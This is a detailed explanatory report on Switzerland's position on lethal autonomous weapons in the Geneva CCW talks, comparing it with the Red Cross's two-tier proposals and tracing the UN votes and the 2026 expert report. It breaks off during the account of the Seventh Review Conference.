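# Switzerland's position on lethal autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks on regulating them

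## What do the Geneva talks decide, and what does the Red Cross ask of them?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss whether such weapons need their own international rules in addition to the general law of war. Switzerland hosts the talks and also takes part in them with its own proposals. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also based in Geneva, has a detailed proposal that is useful to compare with Switzerland's.

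### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) counts any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention as autonomous. The ICRC calls these two steps the weapon's "critical functions", and selecting includes searching for, identifying and tracking a target. After a person switches the system on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. Its software compares the readings with a "target profile" (a generalised description of, say, one type of tank), and a match triggers the strike. That person does not choose the particular object or the exact time and place of the strike, and will probably not know them beforehand.

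A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine does in crude form, and so does a warship's close-in weapon system, a defensive gun or missile launcher that detects and fires at incoming missiles while a human operator watches and can stop it. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the same shipboard example and reports no known use of fully autonomous weapons against human targets so far.

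The definition excludes remotely piloted drones, because an operator picks the target and orders the strike. This holds even if the drone navigates by itself or locks on to a target the operator has already picked. The definition also excludes software that only suggests targets, as long as a person decides on the attack.

That line is clear on paper, but the technical difference is small. Many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets on their own, as the ICRC (2021) pointed out in the background paper to its recommendations, and a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would be enough to let them fire on their own too. At the time, "sentry guns" at certain borders already selected human targets autonomously, although as far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise the shot. Under the definition in the ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems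 to the United Nations Secretary-General*, human input that makes no material difference to target selection or attack does not count as intervention.

UN documents often use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2024 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Laura Bruun drops the word "lethal" because it describes how a weapon is used and its effect, not how it works.

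### Where the law of war comes under strain

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons, and no state in the talks disputes that. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to strike only combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

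These duties bind people, and each calls for a judgement about a particular attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) works through what follows when the user does not know which attack it will be. On the ICRC's reading an attack by an AWS begins at activation, because that is the last point at which the system needs a human being. Whoever activates it must therefore judge every strike it might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is running. (States disagree about when an "attack" begins, so this is an argument and not settled law.)

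Distinguishing lawful targets from protected ones is hardest when the targets are people. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands can look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. States also disagree on what a white flag means. The United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as a surrender. A person can become protected within seconds, and a target profile fixed in advance cannot account for the change. Some objects are easier to classify. A warship or a military radar is a military objective "by nature" and remains one. But a civilian vehicle is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, so a weapon built to hit utility trucks that an army has taken over may also hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

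Proportionality weighs expected harm against military advantage, and both are uncertain. The harm depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes, and the advantage depends on what the target is worth at that moment. The ICRC accepts that a commander who sends loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target) against the radars of one air-defence system may weigh each strike in light of the attack on the whole system. If the strikes aren't linked in this way, each needs its own justification.

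If a weapon fires faster than its supervisor can react, nobody can take the precaution of suspending the attack when a civilian bus appears. The ICRC does not accept the weapon's limits as an excuse, because the law may require the commander to use another weapon that would leave time to intervene or to warn civilians.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines will be more precise than people and will break the law less often. The ICRC answers that humans use the weapons in both cases, so the right comparison is between people attacking targets they chose and people attacking targets they did not specifically choose. That is correct, but the ICRC argues from how the weapons function, not from measured error rates. Its argument is a strong reason for caution, not proof that every autonomous weapon will do worse in every setting. The ICRC's own proposals are consistent with this,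 since they would allow many of these weapons.

### What the talks can and cannot decide

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in protocols, which states accept separately. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), there are five protocols, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another. The parties review the treaty every five years.

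The UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, last updated in March 2025, lists 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Switzerland. The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects, and even a finished protocol binds only the states that accept it. The major military powers can therefore have a say over new rules without the risk of being outvoted.

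It is also why the treaty produces so little. The last new protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. As Bruun observed on the ICRC's law blog, the outright bans in the protocols mostly concern weapons that armed forces had no wish to use. Campaigns to ban weapons that states did want moved elsewhere. The treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) were both negotiated outside the CCW, and none of the five military powers just named has joined either. Choosing a forum therefore partly means choosing between rules that would not bind the main producers and rules they could veto. Ebo (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper from the UN disarmament office, treats this as balancing progress against the legitimacy that consensus brings.

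The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which optimists cite as a precedent, banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war. It is only a partial precedent for autonomous weapons, because armed forces already use them and want more.

The talks began in 2014 as informal meetings of experts. In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Despite its name, it consists of state delegations, and it too decides by consensus. It cannot make law, but it can recommend text to the parties, who then decide whether to open negotiations on a protocol. Its main early result was a set of eleven guiding principles, which the parties adopted in 2019. Under these principles, among other things, IHL applies in full, humans remain responsible, and states should review new weapons for their legality. The principles are too general to commit any state to giving up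 a weapon. In 2021 the GGE tried to go further but could not agree on substantive recommendations, and the Sixth Review Conference that December ended without a mandate to negotiate.

In March 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea tabled draft articles based on existing IHL. In May fourteen delegations, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, tabled a complete draft for a sixth protocol. In November the parties agreed on a mandate acceptable to both camps. The GGE was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an "instrument" in time for the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. It was to do so "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. An instrument may be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so work could continue without settling the main dispute, which is whether new law is needed.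 Russia and the United States, among others, hold that existing law is enough.

The camps increasingly agreed on a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but this left important details unsettled. Bruun found several versions of the approach, including one that would ban "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. In January 2024, SIPRI presented hypothetical weapons to government and outside experts in a project that the Swiss foreign ministry helped to fund. The experts agreed that humans should make targeting decisions, but disagreed about which targets, surroundings and kinds of data processing to allow. A state can also endorse the two-tier approach while holding that the first tier should prohibit only what IHL already forbids.

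### What the Red Cross asks for

The ICRC wants more than that. It is a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva but independent of the Swiss government. Through the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states collectively gave it a mandate to protect and assist victims of war. Its recommendations are not Swiss policy, and Switzerland has its own criteria for what to prohibit. The ICRC is not a party to the CCW, so it can argue in the talks but cannot block decisions.

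It had urged states to set limits since 2015 without saying what legal form they should take. On 12 May 2021 ICRC recommendations called for new, legally binding rules:

1. Prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.
2. Prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons.
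3. Regulate all others through a combination of limits: on the types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature; on the duration, geographical area and scale of use; on the situations of use, such as allowing only places where civilians and civilian objects are absent; and through requirements for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation.

The case for the first prohibition is mostly legal. International humanitarian law already bans weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. A user who cannot tell what will trigger a weapon cannot know what it will hit. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because even developers may be unable to explain why a system produced a given output, and some systems could keep changing after launch. An express ban would clarify which weapons are already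 unlawful.

For the second proposed ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, the ICRC adds an ethical argument to the difficulties with surrender and injury. A machine has no moral agency, and a person who dies because sensor data matched a profile dies without anyone having deliberated about that death. Removing the human also removes the chance that a soldier who could lawfully shoot will choose not to. The proposal only partly follows this argument. Tanks, fighter jets and warships count as military objectives by nature, and they have crews, so a weapon that met every ICRC condition could still kill people whom no one had individually chosen. The ICRC holds that the ethical concern extends to any weapon that endangers people but is most acute where people are the target, which is a defensible compromise.

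The limits in the third recommendation largely describe what careful armed forces were already doing. In 2021 most autonomous weapons operated in autonomous mode for short periods, against projectiles, radars or vehicles, away from civilians and under supervision. The ICRC wanted to write this practice into law before armed forces relaxed it. The limits would still restrict them, since a rule confining these weapons to places without civilians would keep them out of almost any inhabited city.

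On 5 October 2023, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to negotiate a binding treaty and to conclude it by 2026. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* describes machine-learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This is too sweeping, because developers can freeze a trained model before anyone deploys it. The ICRC's later legal analysis is more careful and focuses on systems that users cannot explain or that change after activation.

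Since then the ICRC has refined its recommendations without changing their structure. The March 2024 submission turned them into draft treaty language, extended the prohibitions to developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring the weapons, and required a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism wherever a user cannot switch the weapon off. The later legal paper added that using swarms of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender may breach the rule against denying quarter. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a June ICRC paper for the coming Review Conference, states that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

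By the summer of 2026 the original deadline was out of reach. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August, and the ICRC text now asks for negotiations to begin rather than conclude. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the same month, accepted the GGE chair's draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027 and praised its requirements for human judgement and control. It also asked for a ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people, and for a rule restricting all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The chair's text still included that restriction in December 2025, but it was gone by July. The ICRC warned that without such provisions the text might only restate existing law.

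## What does Switzerland want banned, and what only restricted?

Switzerland wants to ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal has the same two tiers as the Red Cross's, but no separate ban on weapons that target people. In 2017 the Swiss government still had reservations about any ban at all.

### From reservations to a strategy

At the GGE's first session, in November 2017, Switzerland proposed a "compliance-based" approach in a paper (WP.9 in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Under this approach, states would ask whether armed forces could use a given weapon and still meet their existing duties under IHL. They would not first have to agree on which machines count as killer robots.

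Switzerland's earlier working definition covered weapons able to take over tasks regulated by IHL "in partial or full replacement of a human", notably in targeting, according to *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, an article from the Danish Institute for International Studies. That wording could include a weapon that identifies a target but leaves the firing to a person, which the ICRC's definition excludes. By 2024 Switzerland had adopted a narrower definition, close to the ICRC's.

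In a June 2017 report, the Swiss government explained its reservations about a pre-emptive ban, which it said most other states shared. It argued that growing autonomy in weapons should not be stigmatised and could not be stopped anyway. But given the state of robotics and AI at the time, it also found it hard to imagine how anyone could use autonomous weapons without human control and still respect distinction, proportionality and precaution. In effect, it relied on existing law to keep weapons without human control out of use. A 2016 Swiss paper had already set out the applicable rules to show how demanding they were.

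In March 2017 two members of parliament, Beat Flach of the Green Liberals and Chantal Galladé of the Social Democrats, each introduced a motion asking the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, to go further and work for an international ban. Members of six parties supported the motions, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions* (2017). In *For an international prohibition of autonomous weapons* (motion 17.3214), Galladé (2017) argued that algorithms can never tell combatants from civilians with certainty, and that nobody could establish who was responsible for a war crime. Certainty is too high a standard, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to tell them apart, and human soldiers make mistakes too. Her argument about responsibility is stronger, and Switzerland later adopted a criterion that addresses it.

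The Federal Council rejected both requests. Didier Burkhalter, then foreign minister, told parliament that "all issues should be clarified" in Geneva before any decision on a ban, SWI swissinfo.ch's *What's to be done about killer robots?* reported. According to foraus, a Swiss foreign policy think tank, the Federal Council also thought a ban "premature" because it might cover useful systems, such as ones that help prevent collateral damage. Galladé's motion gave grounds for this worry because it defined autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does, and so also covered the guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

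Public opinion seems to have been closer to the motions. In a 2019 YouGov survey commissioned by campaigners, 72% of Swiss respondents wanted their country to support a ban, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Poll*. That does not necessarily mean they would also have given up missile defence. In March of that year, Switzerland had told the CCW that a political declaration was the most promising way forward.

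In January 2021 the security policy committee of the National Council, the lower house, submitted Postulate 21.3012. It asked the government to examine and report on how Switzerland could formulate a doctrine for future autonomous weapons and for AI in its security infrastructure, and how it could promote ethical standards abroad. The Swiss Federal Council answered in February 2022 in its *Arms Control and Disarmament Strategy 2022–2025* (2022).

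The strategy sorts autonomous weapons by their degree of human control rather than by their technology. A "fully autonomous" weapon is designed for, or capable of, operating outside a clear and effective system of human control. A "partially autonomous" weapon also selects and attacks targets by itself after activation, but within a defined framework and under sufficient control. The Swiss Federal Council called this a working hypothesis. Its weakness is that if "fully autonomous" only means "not under effective control", every state can reject such weapons and still disagree about which weapons those are.

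Switzerland also gave up little by rejecting these weapons. The Federal Council wrote that the Swiss armed forces had no need for or interest in them, and that this kind of autonomy made hardly any military sense. It was much more positive about partial autonomy. Only a system that needs no further human action is fast enough to counter a missile or shell arriving at short range.

Under the strategy, how much control a partially autonomous weapon needs depends on its surroundings, capabilities and targets. A weapon aimed at battle tanks needs less immediate control than one aimed at soldiers or bridges, because a tank is very likely to be a lawful target, while soldiers may surrender and a bridge may lose its military significance. The strategy cites two kinds of existing weapons as uncontroversial: short-range defences against missiles and aircraft, and artillery munitions whose sensors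 scan an area, locate a target and trigger the shot.

People can exercise this control long before a strike. Developers can build in a fail-safe for when the weapon leaves its mission parameters, and a recorder that lets investigators trace what it did. The decision to deploy must rest on a human's assessment of the situation, and operators should be able to intervene for as long as "possible and appropriate". The strategy's term ended in 2025, and the Federal Council described its broad lines as not conclusive.

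In 2022, Switzerland introduced a joint paper in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Intervention by Switzerland on behalf of 23 States on joint submission* (2022) names Austria, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria and the Philippines among the sponsors. The sponsors agreed that states must not develop, deploy or use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and that such weapons "are de facto already prohibited". For other autonomous weapons, they suggested limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. They also suggested requiring that people be able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time, and that clear procedures keep operators informed and able to act.

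Most of this matches what the ICRC had recommended ten months earlier. But the suggested limits do not include confining the weapons to places without civilians, and the paper has no ban on weapons that target people.

### The two tiers of 2024

The fullest statement of the position is the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Views of Switzerland on “lethal autonomous weapons systems”*, a submission to the UN Secretary-General dated 24 May 2024. Its first tier is meant to prevent three kinds of weapon above all:

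1. Weapons that are not reliable or predictable enough to do what their operator or commander intends, or that could act outside the parameters set for them.
2. Weapons whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires, for instance because nobody can sufficiently restrict when and how much force they use.
3. Weapons that nobody could otherwise use in accordance with international law, particularly IHL and human rights law.

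The criteria come almost unchanged from the 2022 strategy, which applied them only to "fully autonomous" weapons. The 2024 submission drops that label and adds human rights law, which also governs the use of force outside armed conflict, for example by the police.

Most decisions about which weapons to ban would probably depend on the reliability criterion, which is vague. Switzerland gives no acceptable error rate. Read literally, a ban on anything that "could" act outside its parameters would cover every machine that can malfunction, so states would have to agree on how much risk to accept.

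The second tier covers weapons that people can, in principle, use lawfully. For these, Switzerland wants positive duties to maintain human control, and limits on the weapon's parameters and on where armed forces deploy it. It also wants the rules to take military, security and ethical considerations into account. Its position again gives no figures, such as a maximum number of minutes or a maximum area.

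Human control is central to both tiers, but Switzerland holds that people can exercise it throughout a weapon's life cycle, "notably in the targeting-cycle", and can also build it in at earlier stages. Human Rights Watch (2018), in a statement for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted a stricter rule, with meaningful human control over target selection and engagement "for each individual attack" and a ban on weapons without it. A commander who, before launch, fixes the type of target, the area and the time might satisfy Switzerland, but the campaign could object that nobody controlled the particular strikes that followed. Still, the Swiss strategy does not allow control by design alone, since it requires a person who understands the situation to decide on deployment.

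Other Swiss texts go further than the May submission. *Conventional weapons*, a page on the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' website, lists four kinds of autonomous weapon that Switzerland wants to prohibit under the CCW. Three largely overlap with the criteria above. The fourth is a weapon whose effects cannot be attributed to a responsible commander. Such a weapon might hit only lawful targets and still fail this test if nobody answers for the result. foraus had criticised this gap in responsibility, warning that IHL dates from before modern AI and might leave nobody criminally responsible when a weapon that no human can override breaks the law. In the May submission, human responsibility is a reason for control but not a separate ground for a ban.

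On 26 August 2024 the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni asked the GGE for more specific prohibitions. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Remarks by the Swiss delegation* (2024), Switzerland wanted to prohibit weapons that operate without appropriate control or human judgement, and weapons whose effects are not adequately predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. It also proposed banning systems that can set their own objectives, or can change their initial programme or mission framework without human validation.

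These tests are easier to apply than the May criteria. An engineer can check whether a weapon is able to rewrite its own mission, but would struggle to check whether "nobody could use it lawfully". In the French version of the remarks, the uncontrollable and unpredictable weapons *should be* prohibited (*devraient être interdits*), which calls for a new rule, but in the unofficial English translation they "are prohibited", which could just describe existing law.

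### Where Switzerland and the Red Cross differ

| Question | Switzerland | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban | Ban |
| Weapons that target people | No separate ban; ethics may require more control | Ban |
| Effects that no commander answers for | Ban, on the ministry's website | No separate ban |
| Permitted targets | More control where a target's status can change | Only military objectives by nature |
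| Civilians nearby | Closer control | Use only where civilians are absent, as one possible limit |
| Duration and area | Limits, without figures | Limits, without figures |

Switzerland and the ICRC differ most over autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would ban weapons meant to attack people, however well they work, while Switzerland asks whether people can use them lawfully. In its strategy, Switzerland says only that ethical considerations about control are "relevant" when a weapon might select human beings.

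That is in tension with other things Swiss officials have said. In the same strategy, the Swiss Federal Council holds that decisions with a possible direct effect on human life or death "must not be transferred to machines". Reto Wollenmann, an arms control official at the foreign ministry, said much the same in a January 2023 interview with SWI swissinfo.ch, *‘We don’t want killer robots’*, where he argued that an algorithm cannot decide on life and death. Taken at face value, this principle would require the ICRC's ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and perhaps also a ban on those aimed at crewed tanks. The Swiss criteria do not go that far, and the Swiss texts do not explain why.

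The choice matters because better sensors would answer only some of the objections to targeting people. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, separates the risk of hitting the wrong people from two other concerns. One is that the measures used to manage this risk might weaken people's protection in the long run. The other is procedural, about how and why a person becomes a target at all. Even a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would leave the procedural concern unresolved, and the Swiss legal criteria mainly address the risk of hitting the wrong people.

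### A hypothetical munition

Suppose a state builds a munition that circles over an area, compares what its sensors detect with a profile of battle tanks, and dives at anything that matches. The munition and all the figures here are invented.

In one example, a commander confines an autonomous munition to an area of two by two kilometres for 30 minutes. Reconnaissance has found enemy tanks there and no civilians, and an operator can call the munition off. Switzerland would put this use in the second tier, where weapons are restricted but not banned, and allow it. The ICRC would probably allow it too, because tanks are military objectives by nature, the mission is short and covers a small area, and someone is supervising it. Campaigners who insist on human control over each attack might still object.

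Now the commander sends the same munition over an area of 40 by 40 kilometres, with farms and villages in it, for six hours. The area is 400 times as large and the time 12 times as long, so the munition has 4,800 times as much opportunity to go wrong. Suppose it scans the whole area continuously and mistakes a farm vehicle for a tank once per 10,000 square-kilometre-hours. It would then make one false match in 5,000 flights on the small mission, and roughly one per flight on the large one.

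The weapon is the same in both missions, which makes this a hard case for the Swiss first tier. The test is whether people *can* limit the weapon's effects, and the small mission shows that they can. Switzerland would therefore have to stop the large mission through second-tier limits on area and duration, or rely on the existing duty of precaution. If the munition had no timer or boundary, the first tier would probably apply. The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons also covers weapons that become unpredictable because of how people use them, so it could reach the large mission directly. The ICRC's limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians could also rule it out. Strict Swiss limits would have the same result, but without figures nobody can tell how strict they would be.

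In a last version, the engineers replace the tank profile with that of a person carrying a rifle, and the commander goes back to the small area and 30 minutes. The ICRC would ban this weapon outright. Switzerland would have to ask whether the weapon can recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. If it cannot, it is hard to see how anyone could use it lawfully against troops who might surrender, and the Swiss criteria should exclude it too. If the producer claimed that the weapon reliably recognises surrender, it could argue that the Swiss criteria allow the weapon, though the ICRC would still ban it. Other states would find the producer's claim very difficult to check.

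### Does a ban on unlawful weapons add anything?

An obvious objection to the Swiss first tier is that it bans what is already illegal. The 23 states nearly said so themselves when they used the words "de facto already prohibited". The GGE had also concluded by consensus in 2023 that states must not deploy a weapon of this kind if it cannot comply with international law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

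One reply is that an explicit ban would take effect earlier. The 23 states wanted to stop the development of unlawful weapons as well as their use, and Switzerland writes of preventing their "emergence". The states also thought that national reviews of new weapons were useful but could not deal with every problem. Another reply is the ICRC's point about clarity. In SWI swissinfo.ch's *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’*, an ICRC representative argued that industry and developers need guidance as much as armies do. Switzerland asks for the "codification and progressive development" of the law, so it wants some new rules as well as a restatement of old ones.

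The strength of these replies depends on how the rules are worded. A bare ban on weapons that "cannot be used lawfully" would add little, because each state would judge its own weapons and few would find them unlawful. The August 2024 proposals would add more, because whether a weapon can set its own objectives has a yes-or-no answer. The second tier might add the most, because IHL obliges attackers to take precautions but does not set a maximum flight time or require an off switch.

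Those who wanted a full ban would object to even a well-drafted version of this. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told SWI swissinfo.ch in 2018 that letting a machine take a human life on the battlefield crosses a moral line. foraus argued instead that the damage from a malfunction clearly outweighs any humanitarian benefit. It cited the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who doubted that a robot would hold its fire if a sniper were on the roof of a school full of children. This example is a good argument against using such weapons in cities, but a much weaker one against a missile defence system on a ship. foraus also did not compare how often machines and people make such mistakes.

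A full ban would also be hard to draft. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP, 2021) pointed out that states could ban cluster munitions by defining a category of weapon, while autonomous functions can run on very different platforms or be spread across several. A definition based on the technology would soon be out of date. This supports the Swiss choice to regulate by control and effects, but it doesn't weaken the case for the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which depends on the target rather than the platform.

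Wollenmann gave a more political reason for caution in the 2023 interview with SWI swissinfo.ch, saying that a convention without the major powers and the most technologically advanced countries would be merely symbolic. Campaigners who took the opposite view could point to the landmine treaty, on which Canada had taken the lead. In 2018, Wareham asked what was stopping Switzerland from doing the same for autonomous weapons.

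## How has Switzerland voted and negotiated, and what did the talks produce in 2026?

Switzerland did not take up that suggestion. It has supported resolutions on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, which can adopt them by majority vote, but it wants the negotiations to take place in the CCW, where any one party can block them. Switzerland (2024) argued in its submission to the Secretary-General that the GGE was "uniquely placed" for this work because of its membership and ten years of deliberations. In November 2026 Russia used the consensus rule to block a mandate for treaty negotiations that most parties wanted.

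### Four votes in New York

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2023. Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and in this one the Assembly mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Italian campaigners were therefore optimistic when they said, in a statement carried by Atlas of Wars, that the vote paved the way for negotiating a new international norm. Switzerland, which calls itself a lead sponsor of the resolution, submitted its views in May 2024. Three more texts followed the 2023 resolution.

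| Text | What the Assembly or its committee asked for | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Resolution 79/62, December 2024 | Informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | Completion of the GGE's elements, with a view to future negotiations | 164 | 6 | 7 |
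| First Committee text, 29 October 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Switzerland voted for the first three resolutions and almost certainly for the latest, since it had itself called for negotiations a year earlier. The five states that opposed the latest resolution were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States had supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but changed sides in 2025.

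The 2026 figures are from the committee vote. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December, too late in this case to influence the Review Conference. Switzerland also voted for resolution 79/239 of December 2024, a separate text on military AI in general, which passed by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions.

None of the four texts on autonomous weapons calls for a binding treaty. An "instrument" need not be binding, so a state could vote yes in October 2026 without wanting new law, which makes the 163 votes a poor measure of support for a treaty. In Geneva three weeks later, nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to the SWI swissinfo.ch report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That number is lower partly because a third of UN members are not parties to the CCW.

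The 2025 consultations included states from outside the Geneva talks. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, records in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that he briefed them on the group's work and welcomed states new to the subject. Some treaty supporters saw the General Assembly as a way around the veto, but Switzerland did not. In October 2025 it told the First Committee that the CCW was the most suitable forum for negotiations.

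### What Switzerland endorsed in 2025

From 2024 on, in den Bosch produced successive drafts of what delegates called the "rolling text", which set out elements that an instrument might contain. In September 2025, 39 parties declared it good enough to negotiate on. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists Switzerland among them, along with France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom are not on the list.

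The 39 praised the rolling text for following the two-tier approach and saw growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They did not consider the text finished, but argued that disagreement over details was no reason to wait, because states could use later negotiations to settle any issues still open when the GGE's mandate ended.

Switzerland repeated this in its own name on 23 October. Its delegation told the First Committee in the *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2025) that the rolling text already largely fulfilled the GGE's mandate and that negotiations should follow once the mandate was complete. It added that autonomous weapons raise problems beyond IHL and outside armed conflict, which call for a broader discussion of peace and security.

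The statement supports negotiations on "a future instrument" but leaves open whether it should be legally binding. Switzerland has long been cautious on this point. In 2019 it considered a political declaration the most promising option. In 2024 it asked for "progressive development" of the law but only took note of the Secretary-General's call for a binding treaty, which in diplomatic language is weaker than supporting it. By 2025 it wanted negotiations to start, but still did not make a legally binding outcome a condition.

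### The experts' report of September 2026

The GGE had two sessions left in 2026, one in March and one from 31 August to 4 September. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, that the aim was a non-binding text, adopted by consensus, that could lead to negotiations on prohibitions and regulations.

On 3 September, with a day and a half to go, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft, and Switzerland was the first to respond. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said that many elements were less ambitious than Switzerland would have preferred, but that it could see the draft as a "possible landing zone" given how far apart the delegations were. The delegate said the draft was also the minimum, and warned that any further deletion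 or dilution could jeopardize the whole package.

Switzerland said it would judge the text by three tests:

1. Is it legally sound, and does it preserve existing duties under IHL without weakening them?
2. Does it keep the two tiers, with clear prohibitions of some systems and effective regulation of others?
3. Is it a strong enough basis for the next phase of work?

On a first reading, Switzerland thought the draft passed the three tests. The American delegate called the tests "a nice way to frame" the matter, found the second and third well addressed, and described the remaining one as a technical exercise in stating the law accurately. That exercise can matter a good deal, because states disagree about what the law already requires, and a delegation that does not recognise a duty can ask for softer wording. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction and wanted more "fine-tuning".

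In den Bosch had already removed from the draft a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other issues. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland did not mention it in its first response, although in 2022 Switzerland and 22 other states had wanted to stop the development of unlawful weapons as well as their use.

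The GGE adopted its report by consensus at the end of the session. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, welcomed it as an important step. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, the report defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. The definition is close to Switzerland's own.

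Campaigners objected that the report did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people. The ICRC would also consider this a serious omission, but Switzerland had never asked for a separate ban on such weapons. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks, which found that American and Russian representatives had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. These removals affected Swiss aims more directly, because Switzerland had wanted the rules to reflect ethical considerations. Switzerland still let the report pass, as did every other party.

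### A Swiss president and a Swiss delegation

The Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what would happen next. Its president was Julien Thöni, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. He had presented the Swiss proposals for specific bans to the GGE in August 2024.

Switzerland received the post late. The parties had reserved it for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, but the movement had no candidate. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), another automatic transcript, the Western group nominated Thöni on 17 June 2026. The parties endorsed the nomination a week later by written silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects in time.

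As president, Thöni had to run the conference for all parties and look for an outcome that none of them would block, so his conduct is not evidence of what Switzerland wanted. The national position was the job of the Swiss delegation, and in particular of Reto Wollenmann, by then the foreign ministry's senior adviser on AI and international security.

### The competing proposals

Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on future work, published a draft mandate on 23 October. Under this mandate, states would negotiate for fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and complete a draft protocol by the end. Schialer, like Thöni, was acting as an office-holder. From 28 October, the two held closed consultations with delegations in Geneva.

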